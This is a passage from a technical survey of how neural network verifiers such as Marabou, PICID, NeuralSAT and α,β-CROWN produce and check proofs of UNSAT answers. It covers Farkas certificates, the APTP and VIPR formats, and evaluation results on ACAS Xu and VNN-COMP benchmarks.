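| Difficult, with unbounded variables | 71,221 | 94.89 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 3.86 |

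Missing bounds mattered much more than numerical difficulty. This is encouraging for neural networks because a bounded input region gives every neuron finite bounds. However, these bounds can become very wide in deep networks, and wide bounds absorb errors less well, so the percentages may not carry over.

SCIP's decision was wrong at only 0.0002 percent of the leaves on the easy problems and 0.005 percent on the difficult ones. But one wrong leaf can make the final answer wrong. On the problem AIM-200, SCIP wrongly declared one of 7,414 leaves infeasible and concluded that the whole problem had no solution, although it has one with value 200. In a neural network verifier, this would be a false UNSAT. No repair could have produced a certificate for that leaf, because the leaf was feasible.

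### A certificate system with two checkers

Besides closing leaves, a verifier derives intermediate facts, such as new bounds on neurons. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes certificates for both purposes ("PWL" stands for piecewise linear). All constraints have the form $Av\le b$ with rational numbers, and bounds on variables are rows of $A$ like any others. Each certificate is a rational vector $y$, and there are two checkers:

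| Checker | Claim | Conditions on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| CheckFarkas | No $v$ satisfies $Av\le b$ | $y\ge 0$, $\;y^{T}\!A=0$, $\;y^{T}b<0$ |
| CheckEntail | Every $v$ with $Av\le b$ also satisfies $c\cdot v\le\tau$ | $y\ge 0$, $\;y^{T}\!A=c^{T}$, $\;y^{T}b\le\tau$ |

For example, suppose a ReLU has the input $s=-2x-\frac15$, where $x\ge 0$. Adding twice $-x\le 0$ to $s+2x\le-\frac15$ gives $s\le-\frac15$. CheckEntail accepts the vector $(2,1)$ as a proof of this bound. The ReLU is therefore always inactive, so the verifier never has to split on it.

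Gokavarapu proves that both checkers are sound. By strong duality, CheckEntail is also complete, meaning that if the constraints have a solution, every linear inequality that follows from them has a certificate. By another theorem, a CheckFarkas certificate for constraints on $d$ variables needs at most $d+1$ nonzero multipliers, however many constraints the verifier has added. This helps most when there are far more constraints than variables. In a network, though, $d$ counts the variables for every neuron as well as the inputs, so the limit can still be large.

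In the main worked example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and $z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-\frac34)$. The property to prove is $z_1+z_2\le\frac12$. The line $\frac14x_i$ lies on or above the ReLU's graph throughout this range, so the proof uses $z_i\le\frac14x_i$ instead of splitting on the ReLUs. Adding a quarter of $x_1\le 1$, a quarter of $x_2\le 1$ and these two inequalities gives $z_1+z_2\le\frac12$, so CheckEntail accepts the multipliers $(\frac14,\frac14,1,1)$.

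CheckFarkas cannot prove this property directly. A violation means $z_1+z_2>\frac12$, but the format has no strict inequalities, so the constraint would have to be $z_1+z_2\ge\frac12$, which has a solution because $z_1+z_2=\frac12$ is possible. The example therefore rules out only $z_1+z_2\ge\frac7{12}$, and the entailment certificate covers the values between $\frac12$ and $\frac7{12}$.

The paper's vector for this weaker claim, $(0,0,1,1,1)$, is also wrong. Its last entry is for the constraint $-z_1-z_2\le-\frac7{12}$. The vector leaves the terms $-\frac14x_1$ and $-\frac14x_2$, so CheckFarkas would reject it. Replacing the two zeros with $\frac14$ cancels these terms and gives $0\le-\frac1{12}$, which repairs the proof. The checker for Isac and colleagues' form uses the bounds on $x_1$ and $x_2$ automatically, and a checker that did the same here would have filled in those two entries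 itself.

Gokavarapu tests the system only on small worked examples like these, with no implementation or benchmark results. A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes a verifier that would produce the certificates and outlines how to test it on the VNN-COMP benchmarks. The verifier would also record with a Farkas vector which ReLU phases the proof depends on. In the toy leaf, the vector $(-2,1,0,-2,0)$ uses $f_1=b_1$ from the first ReLU's active phase and $b_2\ge 0$ from the second's. The verifier can then learn the clause that the two ReLUs are never both active, with the vector as its proof.

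## How does a simplex-based verifier write a proof?

A simplex-based verifier keeps a record of how each variable's current bounds follow from the query's equations. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the verifier combines the records for those two bounds into a Farkas vector and stores it at the current leaf of the proof tree. Isac and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou in 2022, and they knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could prove its UNSAT answers.

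### Every contradiction is a clash of bounds

The simplex method reports that linear constraints have no solution in only two situations. Either some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, or a basic variable violates a bound and no other variable in its row can move in a direction that would reduce the violation.

A stuck row also means that two bounds contradict each other. In the toy query from the first section, with both ReLUs active, Marabou reaches the row $b_2=-2x_1+2x_2$ with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$. This gives $b_2=-2$, but an active ReLU requires $b_2\ge 0$. Raising $b_2$ would mean lowering $x_1$ or raising $x_2$, and neither is possible because $x_1$ is at its lower bound and $x_2$ is at its upper bound. The row therefore implies $b_2\le -2$, which contradicts $b_2\ge 0$. In any stuck row, the other variables are all at the bounds that bring the basic variable as close as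 possible to the bound it violates, so the row always implies a contradicting bound.

To turn the row into a proof, the verifier must know which combination of the original equations produced it. Isac and colleagues get this from a simple device. Each original equation has an extra variable of its own, with coefficient 1 and a fixed value. When simplex adds multiples of equations together, the coefficients of the extra variables record the multipliers. In the toy example, with extra variables $s_1$ to $s_5$, the row becomes

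$$-2x_1+2x_2-b_2-2s_1+s_2-2s_4=0,$$

and the last coefficients give the Farkas vector $(-2,1,0,-2,0)$ from the previous section.

### Two vectors per variable

Verifiers do not wait for simplex to get stuck. They constantly derive tighter bounds, and a contradiction may depend on a long chain of them. Isac and colleagues call a bound a ground bound if it comes from the query or a case split, and a dynamic bound if the verifier derived it during the search. From a row $x_i=\sum_j c_jx_j$, the verifier derives a new upper bound by interval arithmetic:

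$$u'(x_i)=\sum_{c_j>0}c_j\,u'(x_j)+\sum_{c_j<0}c_j\,l'(x_j).$$

Here $u'$ and $l'$ are the tightest bounds known so far, which may themselves be dynamic.

One could store a separate proof for every new bound, but a single run can derive many thousands, and most of them play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou instead stores two vectors for each variable, $w_u(x_i)$ for its current upper bound and $w_l(x_i)$ for its current lower bound. Each vector shows how to get the bound directly from the ground bounds, however many steps the verifier took to find it. All the vectors start at zero, since ground bounds need no justification. When the verifier tightens an upper bound using a row $e$, it also updates the vector:

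$$w_u(x_i)=\sum_{c_j>0}c_j\,w_u(x_j)+\sum_{c_j<0}c_j\,w_l(x_j)+\mathrm{coef}(e).$$

This is the formula for the bound with vectors in place of numbers, plus $\mathrm{coef}(e)$, the multipliers that produce the row from the original equations. Lower bounds work the same way with $u$ and $l$ exchanged.

For the toy query with both ReLUs active, three updates are enough:

| New bound | Row used | Stored vector | Equation the vector gives |
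|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1\ge 1$ | $b_1=x_1-x_2$ | $(1,0,0,0,0)$ | $b_1=x_1-x_2$ |
| $f_1\ge 1$ | $f_1=b_1$ | $(1,0,0,1,0)$ | $f_1=x_1-x_2$ |
| $b_2\le -2$ | $b_2=-2f_1$ | $(-2,1,0,-2,0)$ | $b_2=-2x_1+2x_2$ |

In the last column, only the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear on the right, and their bounds come from the query. The proof no longer needs the bound on $f_1$, which the verifier used to find the bound on $b_2$.

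With $n$ variables and $m$ equations, the verifier stores $2nm$ numbers, regardless of how many bounds it derives. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a query has roughly 600 variables and 300 equations before Marabou adds its own. At that size, the vectors take about 3 MB in double precision, while storing a separate vector for each of 100,000 tightenings would take 240 MB.

When the bounds of some $x_i$ contradict each other, the verifier writes the difference $w=w_u(x_i)-w_l(x_i)$ into the leaf. This difference is a valid Farkas vector. For any values $V$ within the ground bounds, $x_i+w_u^{T}\!AV$ is at most $u'(x_i)$ and $x_i+w_l^{T}\!AV$ is at least $l'(x_i)$, by construction. Subtracting gives $w^{T}\!AV\le u'(x_i)-l'(x_i)<0$, which is the condition the checker tests.

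After a case split, the bounds that the split introduces become ground bounds, and the verifier resets their vectors to zero. The new node inherits all other vectors from its parent. They remain valid because a split can only tighten ground bounds. For example, suppose a vector gives $y=x-z$. With $x\le 4$ and $z\ge 1$, it proves $y\le 3$. If a split lowers the upper bound of $x$ to 2, the same vector proves $y\le 1$. This is tighter than the bound the verifier had recorded, so the recorded bound still holds.

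### The proof tree for the toy query

In the example by Isac and colleagues, the verifier first splits on the first ReLU. It closes the inactive case immediately and splits the active case on the second ReLU. The resulting tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Constraints from the splits | Evidence | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | $b_1\le 0$, $f_1=0$ | $(-1,0,0)$ | $-x_1+x_2+b_1$ must be 0 but is at most $-1$ |
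| First active, second inactive | $f_1=b_1$, $b_1\ge 0$, $b_2\le 0$, $f_2=0$ | the symbol $f_2$ | $f_2$ must be 0 and at least 0.25 |
| Both active | $f_1=b_1$, $b_1\ge 0$, $f_2=b_2$, $b_2\ge 0$ | $(-2,1,0,-2,0)$ | $-2x_1+2x_2-b_2$ must be 0 but is at most $-2$ |

The first vector comes from the bookkeeping described above. The split sets the upper bound of $b_1$ to 0, whose vector is zero, and the row $b_1=x_1-x_2$ gives the lower bound 1, whose vector is $(1,0,0)$. Subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's gives $(-1,0,0)$. It has three entries because the query starts with three equations and this split adds bounds but no equation. In the middle leaf, two ground bounds contradict each other, so the certificate only has to identify the variable.

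The example includes an extra bound, $b_1\le 0.5$, which makes the splits unnecessary. With it, $-x_1+x_2+b_1$ is at most $-0.5$ at the root, so $(-1,0,0)$ refutes the whole query. Without the extra bounds on $b_1$, $b_2$ and $f_1$, the linear constraints at the root have a solution, and the three-leaf tree is a valid proof of the original query.

### Lemmas for what equations cannot express

Some useful bounds follow from the shape of the ReLU rather than from any equation. If $b_2\le 0$, the second ReLU outputs 0, so $f_2\le 0$. No Farkas vector can prove this at the root, because the linear constraints there allow $f_1=0.5$, $b_2=-1$ and $f_2=0.3$. The verifier therefore records such a step as a lemma containing the new bound, the name of the rule that produced it and a Farkas vector for the bound it started from.

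The checker accepts only rules from a list fixed in advance. Isac and colleagues give five for a ReLU with input $b$ and output $f$:

| Known bound | Derived bound |
|---|---|
| $f\ge l$, where $l>0$ | $b\ge l$ |
| $b\ge l$, where $l>0$ | $f\ge l$ |
| $f\le u$ | $b\le u$ |
| $b\le u$, where $u\le 0$ | $f\le 0$ |
| $b\le u$, where $u>0$ | $f\le u$ |

This list is part of the trusted base, so its side conditions must be correct. Without the condition $u>0$ in the last rule, a proof could derive $f\le -1$ from $b\le -1$. That contradicts $f\ge 0$, so the checker would accept an UNSAT answer for a query that may well have a violation.

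A single lemma can replace the entire tree for the toy query. Since $f_1\ge 0$, the equation $b_2=-2f_1$ gives $b_2\le 0$, with the vector $(0,1,0)$. The fourth rule then gives $f_2\le 0$, which contradicts $f_2\ge 0.25$. The certificate, which is the short proof from the first section, has one node, one lemma and no splits.

A lemma's bound counts as a ground bound in its node and every node below it. Later vectors can build on it, so the verifier must keep the lemma and its proof. The $O(nm)$ limit covers the vectors for current bounds but not the lemmas or the tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits in the tree, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

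### What the checker has to do

The checker walks through the tree from the root, always finishing one branch before it starts the next. It has five tasks:

1. Read the query and confirm that the constraints at the root match it.
2. At each split, confirm that the children are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, so that no case is missing.
3. Keep a list of the equations and bounds that hold at the current node, and update it on entering a new one.
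4. For each lemma, check the Farkas vector for the starting bound and confirm that the named rule is on the list and applies.
5. At each leaf, combine the equations as the vector prescribes and confirm that the result cannot reach 0.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines the tree in two lines of code as either a leaf with a list of numbers or a split with two smaller trees. The checker did not yet support lemmas.

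Isac and colleagues propose that when a leaf fails and an SMT solver such as cvc5 has to settle it, the solver's proof should replace the faulty vector in the tree.

### The first evaluation

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, 180 queries in total. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them. The proofs for these together had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each.

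The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. One rejected leaf invalidates a proof, so 16 of the 113 proofs failed. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but the proof for one query had many. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query's equations are numerically difficult, for example because some coefficients are very small. As the previous section described, cvc5 confirmed that all 77 leaves were UNSAT, so Marabou's 113 answers were right unless there was an error in a step that the proofs did not cover.

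This result also suggests using a fast verifier for most leaves and an exact solver for the few that fail.

Proof production added 5.7 percent to Marabou's running time on average, and checking took 66.5 percent less time than solving. These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but they come from one family of small networks. The 5.7 percent also covers only the bookkeeping, not the slowdown from doing without some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds. Marabou has many such methods, but in the time available the researchers could equip only one, interval arithmetic on single rows, to produce proofs. They switched off the unsupported methods for the experiment, and a user who wants proofs must do without them too.

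### Preprocessing remains outside the proof

The researchers left one unsupported component on, the step in which Marabou simplifies the query before the search begins. The proof starts only after this step, so the root of the tree holds the simplified query, and comparing that query with the certificate cannot reveal a mistake in the simplification.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how preprocessing adds variables, merges those that are always equal, removes constants and renumbers the rest. Preprocessing also propagates bounds through the network repeatedly, and replaces a ReLU with a linear constraint when it finds that the ReLU can only be active or only inactive. If a bug made it fix a ReLU in the wrong phase, the search could miss every violation. The checker would then accept the certificate, because it would be a correct proof about the wrong query.

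Preprocessing alone can show that an easy query is UNSAT, and Marabou then gives that answer without writing a proof. This would happen with the toy query, because propagating bounds is enough to settle it.

### How Marabou's proofs have changed

Newer versions of Marabou split cases by changing only bounds, without adding equations. For each ReLU, preprocessing adds a variable $a=f-b$, which is never negative because a ReLU's output is at least as large as its input. To fix the ReLU as active, the verifier sets $b\ge 0$ and $a\le 0$. Wu and colleagues found that splitting this way cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. It also simplifies the certificate, since every vector in the tree has the same length.

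As of 2024, however, proof production worked with only some of Marabou's features. It did not support parallel solving. The proofs also did not cover a form of bound propagation, called DeepPoly or CROWN, that Marabou runs by default at every new node of the search to tighten its bounds.

Proof production has since grown to cover other activation functions. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) produced and checked proofs for a small wine classifier with 64 ReLUs, 32 leaky ReLUs, which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero, and 16 max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of several values. In the same paper, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries when it kept every lemma under a 16 GB limit. When it removed the lemmas that the proof did not use, it never ran out of memory, although 29 queries then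 ran out of time.

### Learning clauses from proofs

The information in a proof can also speed up the search. In 2022, Isac and colleagues planned to use Farkas vectors for clause learning, which SAT solvers use to avoid repeating a failed combination of guesses. When a verifier closes a leaf, the simplest clause to learn is that the splits leading there cannot all hold, but this rules out only that leaf. A more useful clause omits the splits that were not needed to close the leaf, which can be identified from the proof.

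Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It computes the combined equation for the leaf and looks up the origin of every bound that the proof uses:

- If the bound comes from the original query, the algorithm adds nothing to the clause.
- If the bound comes from a case split, it adds the opposite of that split.
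- If the bound comes from a lemma, it examines the lemma's own proof in the same way, using only bounds that the verifier knew at that point.

The toy query shows what this can achieve. Suppose that the verifier has fixed both ReLUs as active. In the newer encoding, the fourth equation is $f_1-b_1-a_1=0$, and the vector $(-2,1,0,2,0)$ gives

$$-2x_1+2x_2-b_2-2a_1=0.$$

The left side is at most $-2$, so the leaf is impossible. The bounds on $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from the query, and $a_1\ge 0$ holds in either phase of the first ReLU. Only $b_2\ge 0$ comes from a split. The verifier therefore derives that the second ReLU is never active, which is stronger than deriving that the two ReLUs are never both active. It can now undo both splits and fix the second ReLU as inactive. Then $f_2=0$, which contradicts $f_2\ge 0.25$, and the search ends without checking the case where the first ReLU is inactive.

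Learned clauses may also help with later queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses them when a new query is about the same network and its input region and violation condition are contained in those of the old query. Any violating input for the new query would also be one for the old query, so every clause still holds. For example, the clause about the second ReLU remains true if the user narrows $x_1$ from $[2,3]$ to $[2.5,3]$. A certificate for the new query would have to include the proof of each reused clause.

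### Proofs from a SAT solver and Marabou combined

The resulting tool, PICID, divides the search between two programs. The SAT solver CaDiCaL represents each ReLU's phase as a true-or-false variable and manages the clauses. Marabou handles the linear constraints, picks the next split whenever CaDiCaL requests one, and reports contradictions along with the clauses it derives from their proofs.

The certificate is a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause, as in SAT solving, and it no longer has to follow the shape of the search tree. Some of the clauses have arithmetic proofs. CaDiCaL supplies its steps in the LRAT format, and PICID translates them into Alethe, an established proof format for SMT solvers. The independent checker Carcara can then check the whole file.

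PICID has to convert Marabou's vectors, because they contain multipliers only for the equations, whereas Alethe also requires one for each bound. In the toy leaf, the combined equation has the coefficients $-2$, $2$, $-1$ and $-2$ for $x_1$, $x_2$, $b_2$ and $a_1$. PICID would therefore give the bounds $x_1\ge 2$, $x_2\le 1$, $b_2\ge 0$ and $a_1\ge 0$ the multipliers 2, 2, 1 and 2. Adding the equation and the multiplied bounds cancels all the variables and leaves the false statement $-2\ge 0$. PICID uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic for this conversion, although the rest of Marabou still rounds.

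Marabou tests each vector before writing it. If the test fails, PICID writes a "hole", a step that states a clause without proof. Carcara checks everything else and reports that the proof has a hole. The user then knows which part still needs a proof and can pass it to an exact solver.

PICID can also run in parallel. It divides the query into smaller ones, each with its own SAT solver and proof, and one process joins the proofs at the end. Isac and colleagues tested it on four VNN-COMP benchmarks, using 16 cores for the parallel version. The table compares the number of UNSAT answers and shows what happened to the parallel version's proofs:

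| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou with Alethe proofs | PICID | PICID in parallel | Proofs from the parallel version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 95 | 110 | 98 valid, 1 with holes, 11 too large to check within the limits |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 6 valid, 2 with holes, 2 invalid |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 202 | 246 | 263 | 216 valid, 1 too large to check, 46 not written |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 165 | 209 | 215 | 207 valid, 8 not written |

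On UNSAT queries that all the methods solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou with Alethe proofs, and its parallel version was 4 to 10.2 times as fast. Part of this gain offsets the overhead of writing proofs in the new Alethe format, which slowed Marabou down by 18 to 60 percent on UNSAT queries.

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the proofs were valid. For the parallel version of PICID, that percentage counts only the 532 proofs that Carcara finished checking, of which 527 were valid. That version gave 598 UNSAT answers, so only 88 percent of them had a proof that Carcara confirmed as valid. Most of the others were queries solved in preprocessing, for which PICID writes no proof.

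The failures on CERSYVE, a benchmark of networks for control systems, are the most informative results. On one query, PICID wrongly answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a violation, and PICID's proof had holes where the error could have occurred. Checking the proof exposed the false answer, and would have done so even if no other tool had found the violation. In 2022, by contrast, every failed leaf turned out to be a bad proof of a true statement. Carcara also rejected PICID's proofs for two other UNSAT answers on CERSYVE.

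### What still has no proof

The proofs now cover more of Marabou than they did in 2022, but not the methods that make today's fastest verifiers fast:

| Feature | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simplex, case splits and interval arithmetic on rows | Yes |
| ReLU | Yes |
| Leaky ReLU and max pooling | In Marabou's own format, but not in PICID |
| Clause learning and parallel solving | In PICID |
| Preprocessing | No |
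| Bound propagation such as DeepPoly and CROWN | No |
| Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid | No |

Omitting bound propagation hurts performance the most. This technique replaces each ReLU with linear bounds on its output, and a certificate would have to prove that each bound is valid. NeuralSAT, which uses bound propagation, answered all 180 ACAS Xu queries in the same experiment, while PICID answered 155 even with 16 cores. NeuralSAT also writes proofs, but its checker could confirm only 58 of its 135 UNSAT answers, compared with 98 of PICID's 110.

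## Can one proof format serve many branch-and-bound verifiers?

One proof format can serve many branch-and-bound verifiers if it records only what they have in common, which is how they split the query into cases. Such a certificate is short and easy to write, but it doesn't show why any case is impossible, so the checker has to work that out itself. APTP, the main format of this kind for neural networks, comes with a checker that solves every case with the commercial optimiser Gurobi, which makes Gurobi part of the trusted base. VIPR, a format for integer programs, records every step of the reasoning, but few solvers can write it.

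### Every case, and no solution in any of them

Whatever bounds and splitting rules a verifier uses, its certificate must prove that the leaves together cover the whole query and that no leaf contains a violating input. Refuting the leaves takes most of the work, but if they don't cover the query, a violating input could still exist outside them.

For example, take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1 and the output $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where a violation means $y\ge 1.5$. The query is SAT, because $x_1=x_2=1$ gives $y=2$. Splitting on one ReLU and then the other gives three leaves:

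| Leaf | Largest possible $y$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | $0+1=1$ | Impossible |
| First active, second inactive | $1+0=1$ | Impossible |
| Both active | $1+1=2$ | Contains a violation |

Suppose a bug makes the verifier omit the last case from the certificate. The other two leaves are impossible and pass every test, so a checker that tested only the leaves would accept an UNSAT answer for a SAT query.

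A checker can find the gap by counting. A leaf that fixes $k$ ReLUs covers a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all the combinations of phases. The two leaves above cover a half and a quarter, so a quarter is missing. Counting works only when no two leaves overlap. For an arbitrary list of overlapping cases, deciding whether they cover everything is as hard as refuting a SAT formula. In a tree it is easy, because the checker only has to confirm that every inner node has two children that fix the same ReLU in opposite phases. (A formally verified checker also needs a machine-checked proof that this rule is enough.)

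Verifiers also split the input region. In the toy query from the first section, a verifier could divide the range $[2,3]$ of $x_1$ into $[2,2.5]$ and $[2.5,3]$. A ReLU split covers every case because a ReLU has only two phases, but for an input split the checker must compare the endpoints to confirm that the pieces leave no gap. If the pieces were $[2,2.499]$ and $[2.5,3]$, neither would cover a violation at 2.4995. Input splits work well for networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu. They are less useful for images, where halving the range of one pixel among thousands barely changes the bounds. ReLU splits can end once every ReLU is fixed, because the remaining problem is linear, but there is no such limit on how many times a verifier may have to halve the input region.

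### A proof that lists only the splits

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) introduces activation pattern tree proofs (APTP). An activation pattern is a list of ReLUs with a phase for each. The format builds on the observation that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, MN-BaB, OVAL, nnenum and Marabou all alternate between splitting on neurons and computing bounds. The only extra step such a verifier needs to produce a proof is to record the activation pattern of each branch it closes.

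An APTP file declares the input, output and hidden variables, then states the input region, the violation and the list of leaves. It omits the weights and biases, which the checker reads from the ONNX file. The worked example in the paper has two inputs, four ReLUs and four leaves:

| Line in the proof | Case | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| `(and (< N_4 0))` | ReLU 4 inactive | 8 |
| `(and (< N_2 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 4 active, 2 inactive | 4 |
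| `(and (>= N_2 0) (>= N_1 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 4, 2 and 1 active | 2 |
| `(and (>= N_2 0) (< N_1 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 4 and 2 active, 1 inactive | 2 |

The leaves cover all 16 combinations. ReLU 3 does not appear because the verifier never had to split on it. The grammar would also allow a line to restrict an input. But the paper defines the proof tree by splits on neurons, so a verifier that divides the input region would need an extension.

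### How the checker decides a leaf

The checker, APTPchecker, is about 800 lines of Python. It first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree, then translates the query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). For a ReLU with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $v$, it adds a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge z,\qquad v\le a\,u,\qquad v\le z-l(1-a).$$

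If $a=1$, the last constraint becomes $v\le z$, so $v=z$ and the ReLU is active. If $a=0$, the third constraint becomes $v\le 0$, so $v=0$ and the ReLU is inactive. For each leaf, the checker fixes the phases that the leaf lists and uses Gurobi to check whether the remaining problem has a solution. It certifies the proof if Gurobi returns "infeasible" for every leaf.

Each of these problems is a simple linear program only when every ReLU has a known phase, though Duong and colleagues describe them all that way. In their tests, the problems had hundreds of undecided ReLUs on average. A verifier can close such a leaf early because its bounds rule out a violation whatever the phases of the undecided ReLUs. The certificate omits those bounds and the coefficients behind them, so Gurobi has to find its own proof, perhaps by branch and bound inside the leaf. Checking an APTP leaf may therefore be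 a hard verification query in its own right. DRAT proofs for SAT solvers also omit the reasons for each step, but a DRAT checker can recover them in polynomial time by unit propagation.

Three optimisations reduce the work:

- Stabilisation computes bounds on each neuron over the whole input region. When a ReLU turns out to be always active or always inactive, the checker replaces it with a linear equation.
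- Pruning tries to refute a leaf's parent once the leaf itself has passed. If the parent is impossible too, the checker skips the leaf's sibling and moves further up the tree.
- Parallel checking gives different leaves to different processor cores.

Pruning alone let the checker finish 5 percent more problems, stabilisation alone 36 percent more, and the two together 46 percent more. With pruning, the checker also sometimes proves more than the certificate requires. If pruning succeeded all the way up to the root, the checker would have solved the query without needing the tree.

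### What the tests found

Duong and colleagues used 400 UNSAT queries, 25 for each of 16 image classifiers. Eight of the networks were fully connected, with 64 to 3,072 neurons, and eight were convolutional, with 320 to 3,920. The time limit was 1,000 seconds for solving, writing the proof and checking it. NeuralSAT with APTPchecker finished 363 queries, while Marabou with its own checker finished 70, only one of them on a convolutional network. These counts depend on the whole pipeline, so a slow verifier lowers the count even if its checker is fast.

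The conference slides by Duong and colleagues compare the checkers more directly, on 54 queries that Marabou had solved:

| Checker | Median time (s) | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's | 4 | 204 | 785 |
| APTPchecker | 3 | 9 | 38 |

(The slides swap the labels "mean" and "median", but the mean could not be 4 seconds if the median were 204.) It seems odd that solving the leaves again takes less time than checking vectors that Marabou has already computed. The likely reason is pruning, because Gurobi can refute a large part of the tree in one step, whereas Marabou's checker has to visit every leaf.

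The team also added proof logging to α,β-CROWN and tested two configurations of it and two of NeuralSAT. Each configuration solved between 337 and 400 queries, and APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7 and 99.4 percent of its proofs. The team attributes unfinished checks to leaves too hard for the solver. Without optimisations, most trees had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but 17 were larger and the largest had more than 10,000.

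The best configuration of each verifier produced a different kind of proof:

| Verifier | Cases per proof, mean (median) | Undecided ReLUs per case, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 (36) | 601 (545) |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 (180) | 414 (179) |

NeuralSAT gives the checker fewer but harder problems. Duong and colleagues suggest that a verifier could split further than it needs to, which would produce more leaves but make each one easier to check and let more of them be checked in parallel. Developers could also use the fastest settings while working on a network and switch to settings that suit the checker once every property holds.

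These results may not hold for other kinds of networks. The team left out residual networks, which the checker did not yet support, and ACAS Xu, whose queries the verifiers could solve without splitting on ReLUs.

### Logging more or solving again

An accepted APTP proof protects the user against many bugs in the verifier, including errors in its bound propagation, its GPU code and its record of open branches. It does not protect against errors in the Gurobi solver, which the correctness argument for APTPchecker assumes is right. The paper suggests running several solvers as a safeguard. The developers also tested the checker with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program, after removing the optimisations and replacing Gurobi with a trivial calculation. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before it reached its time limit. Because Gurobi was replaced, the test supports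 only the logic that combines the results of the leaves.

Because of rounding, Gurobi failed to find the violations in the $\omega+1-\omega$ networks, and a checker that uses it on similar problems could make the same mistake. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also use Gurobi for some problems, so one flaw could affect both the verifier and the checker.

The user must also trust the bounds $l$ and $u$ in the MILP, because APTPchecker computes them itself. In the example with two ReLUs, suppose it wrongly set $u=0.6$ for both. Then $y$ could be at most 1.2, and the leaf that contains the violation would look infeasible.

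A verifier can avoid all this by logging more, but this makes the file larger. In a network with 1,000 ReLUs, a Farkas vector has about 1,000 multipliers or more, which take about 8 KB or more in double precision, while a leaf with ten splits takes roughly 150 bytes in APTP. Logging also restricts the verifier to methods whose reasoning it can write down, which is why Marabou had to switch off some of its bound tightening. In *Picid*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) expect NeuralSAT to be faster than their own tool for this reason, but they expect its proofs to be far less detailed and to need more work to translate into a standard format. A separate program could do that work after the search, much as elaborators add hints to DRAT proofs. It would solve each leaf once and write down the reasons, and a small exact checker could then replace Gurobi.

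### How VIPR records every step

Integer programming already has a format with that level of detail. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* introduced VIPR, in which a certificate lists the constraints of the problem and then derives new ones until it reaches a contradiction such as $0\ge 1$. Eifler and Gleixner (2023), in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, call it a "tree-less encoding" of the leaves. The original paper explains it with three constraints on whole numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ that have no solution:

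$$(1)\ 2x_1+3x_2\ge 1\qquad (2)\ 3x_1-4x_2\le 2\qquad (3)\ -x_1+6x_2\le 3$$

| Step | Statement | Reason | Assumptions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $x_1\le 0$ | Assume | 4 |
| 5 | $x_1\ge 1$ | Assume | 5 |
| 6 | $x_2\le 0$ | Assume | 6 |
| 7 | $0\ge 1$ | $(1)-2\,(4)-3\,(6)$ | 4, 6 |
| 8 | $x_2\ge 1$ | Assume | 8 |
| 9 | $0\ge 1$ | $-\frac13(3)-\frac13(4)+2\,(8)$ | 4, 8 |
| 10 | $x_2\ge\frac14$ | $-\frac14(2)+\frac34(5)$ | 5 |
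| 11 | $x_2\ge 1$ | Round up 10 | 5 |
| 12 | $0\ge 1$ | $-\frac13(2)-(3)+\frac{14}3(11)$ | 5 |
| 13 | $0\ge 1$ | Unsplit 7 and 9 on 6 and 8 | 4 |
| 14 | $0\ge 1$ | Unsplit 12 and 13 on 5 and 4 | None |

A case split appears as two assumptions. A linear combination works like a Farkas vector, and a negative multiplier turns a "$\le$" constraint into a "$\ge$" one. Rounding is valid in step 11 because $x_2$ is a whole number. An unsplit step merges two cases. Steps 7 and 9 reach the same contradiction, one assuming $x_2\le 0$ and the other $x_2\ge 1$. Every whole number satisfies one of these assumptions, so the contradiction holds without assuming either.

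This bookkeeping also ensures that the cases cover every possibility. If the solver left out the case in steps 8 and 9, it could not justify step 13, and every later contradiction would still depend on an assumption. The checker accepts a proof of infeasibility only if its last line is a contradiction that depends on no assumptions.

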